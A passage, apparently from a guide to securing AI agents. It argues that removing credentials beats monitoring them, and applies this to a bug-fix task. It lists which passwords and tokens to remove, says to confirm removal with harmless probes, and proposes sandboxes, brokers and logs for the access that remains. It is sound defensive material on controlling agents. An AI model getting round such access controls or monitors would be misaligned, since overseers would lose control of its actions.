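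Removing access can also take less effort than monitoring it. In the graph, taking away a credential deletes an arrow, so the team no longer needs a check on that route. Monitoring requires ongoing work on rules and reviews, and it adds delays, such as the wait for AgentBouncer's decisions. Removing a password doesn't delay tasks that don't need it. Removal also works equally well against mistakes and attacks. The joint guidance goes further and suggests that organisations consider whether a low-value process needs to exist at all before giving it to an agent.

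For the discount fix, the team can remove the customer database password, the production token and the developer's administrator rights. It should then try harmless requests from inside the agent's environment to confirm that the access is gone, because a forgotten token could still grant it. The agent can't do the work without access to read bug reports, run the tests and push a draft branch, so it makes sense to spend money on sandboxes, brokers and logs for that access.
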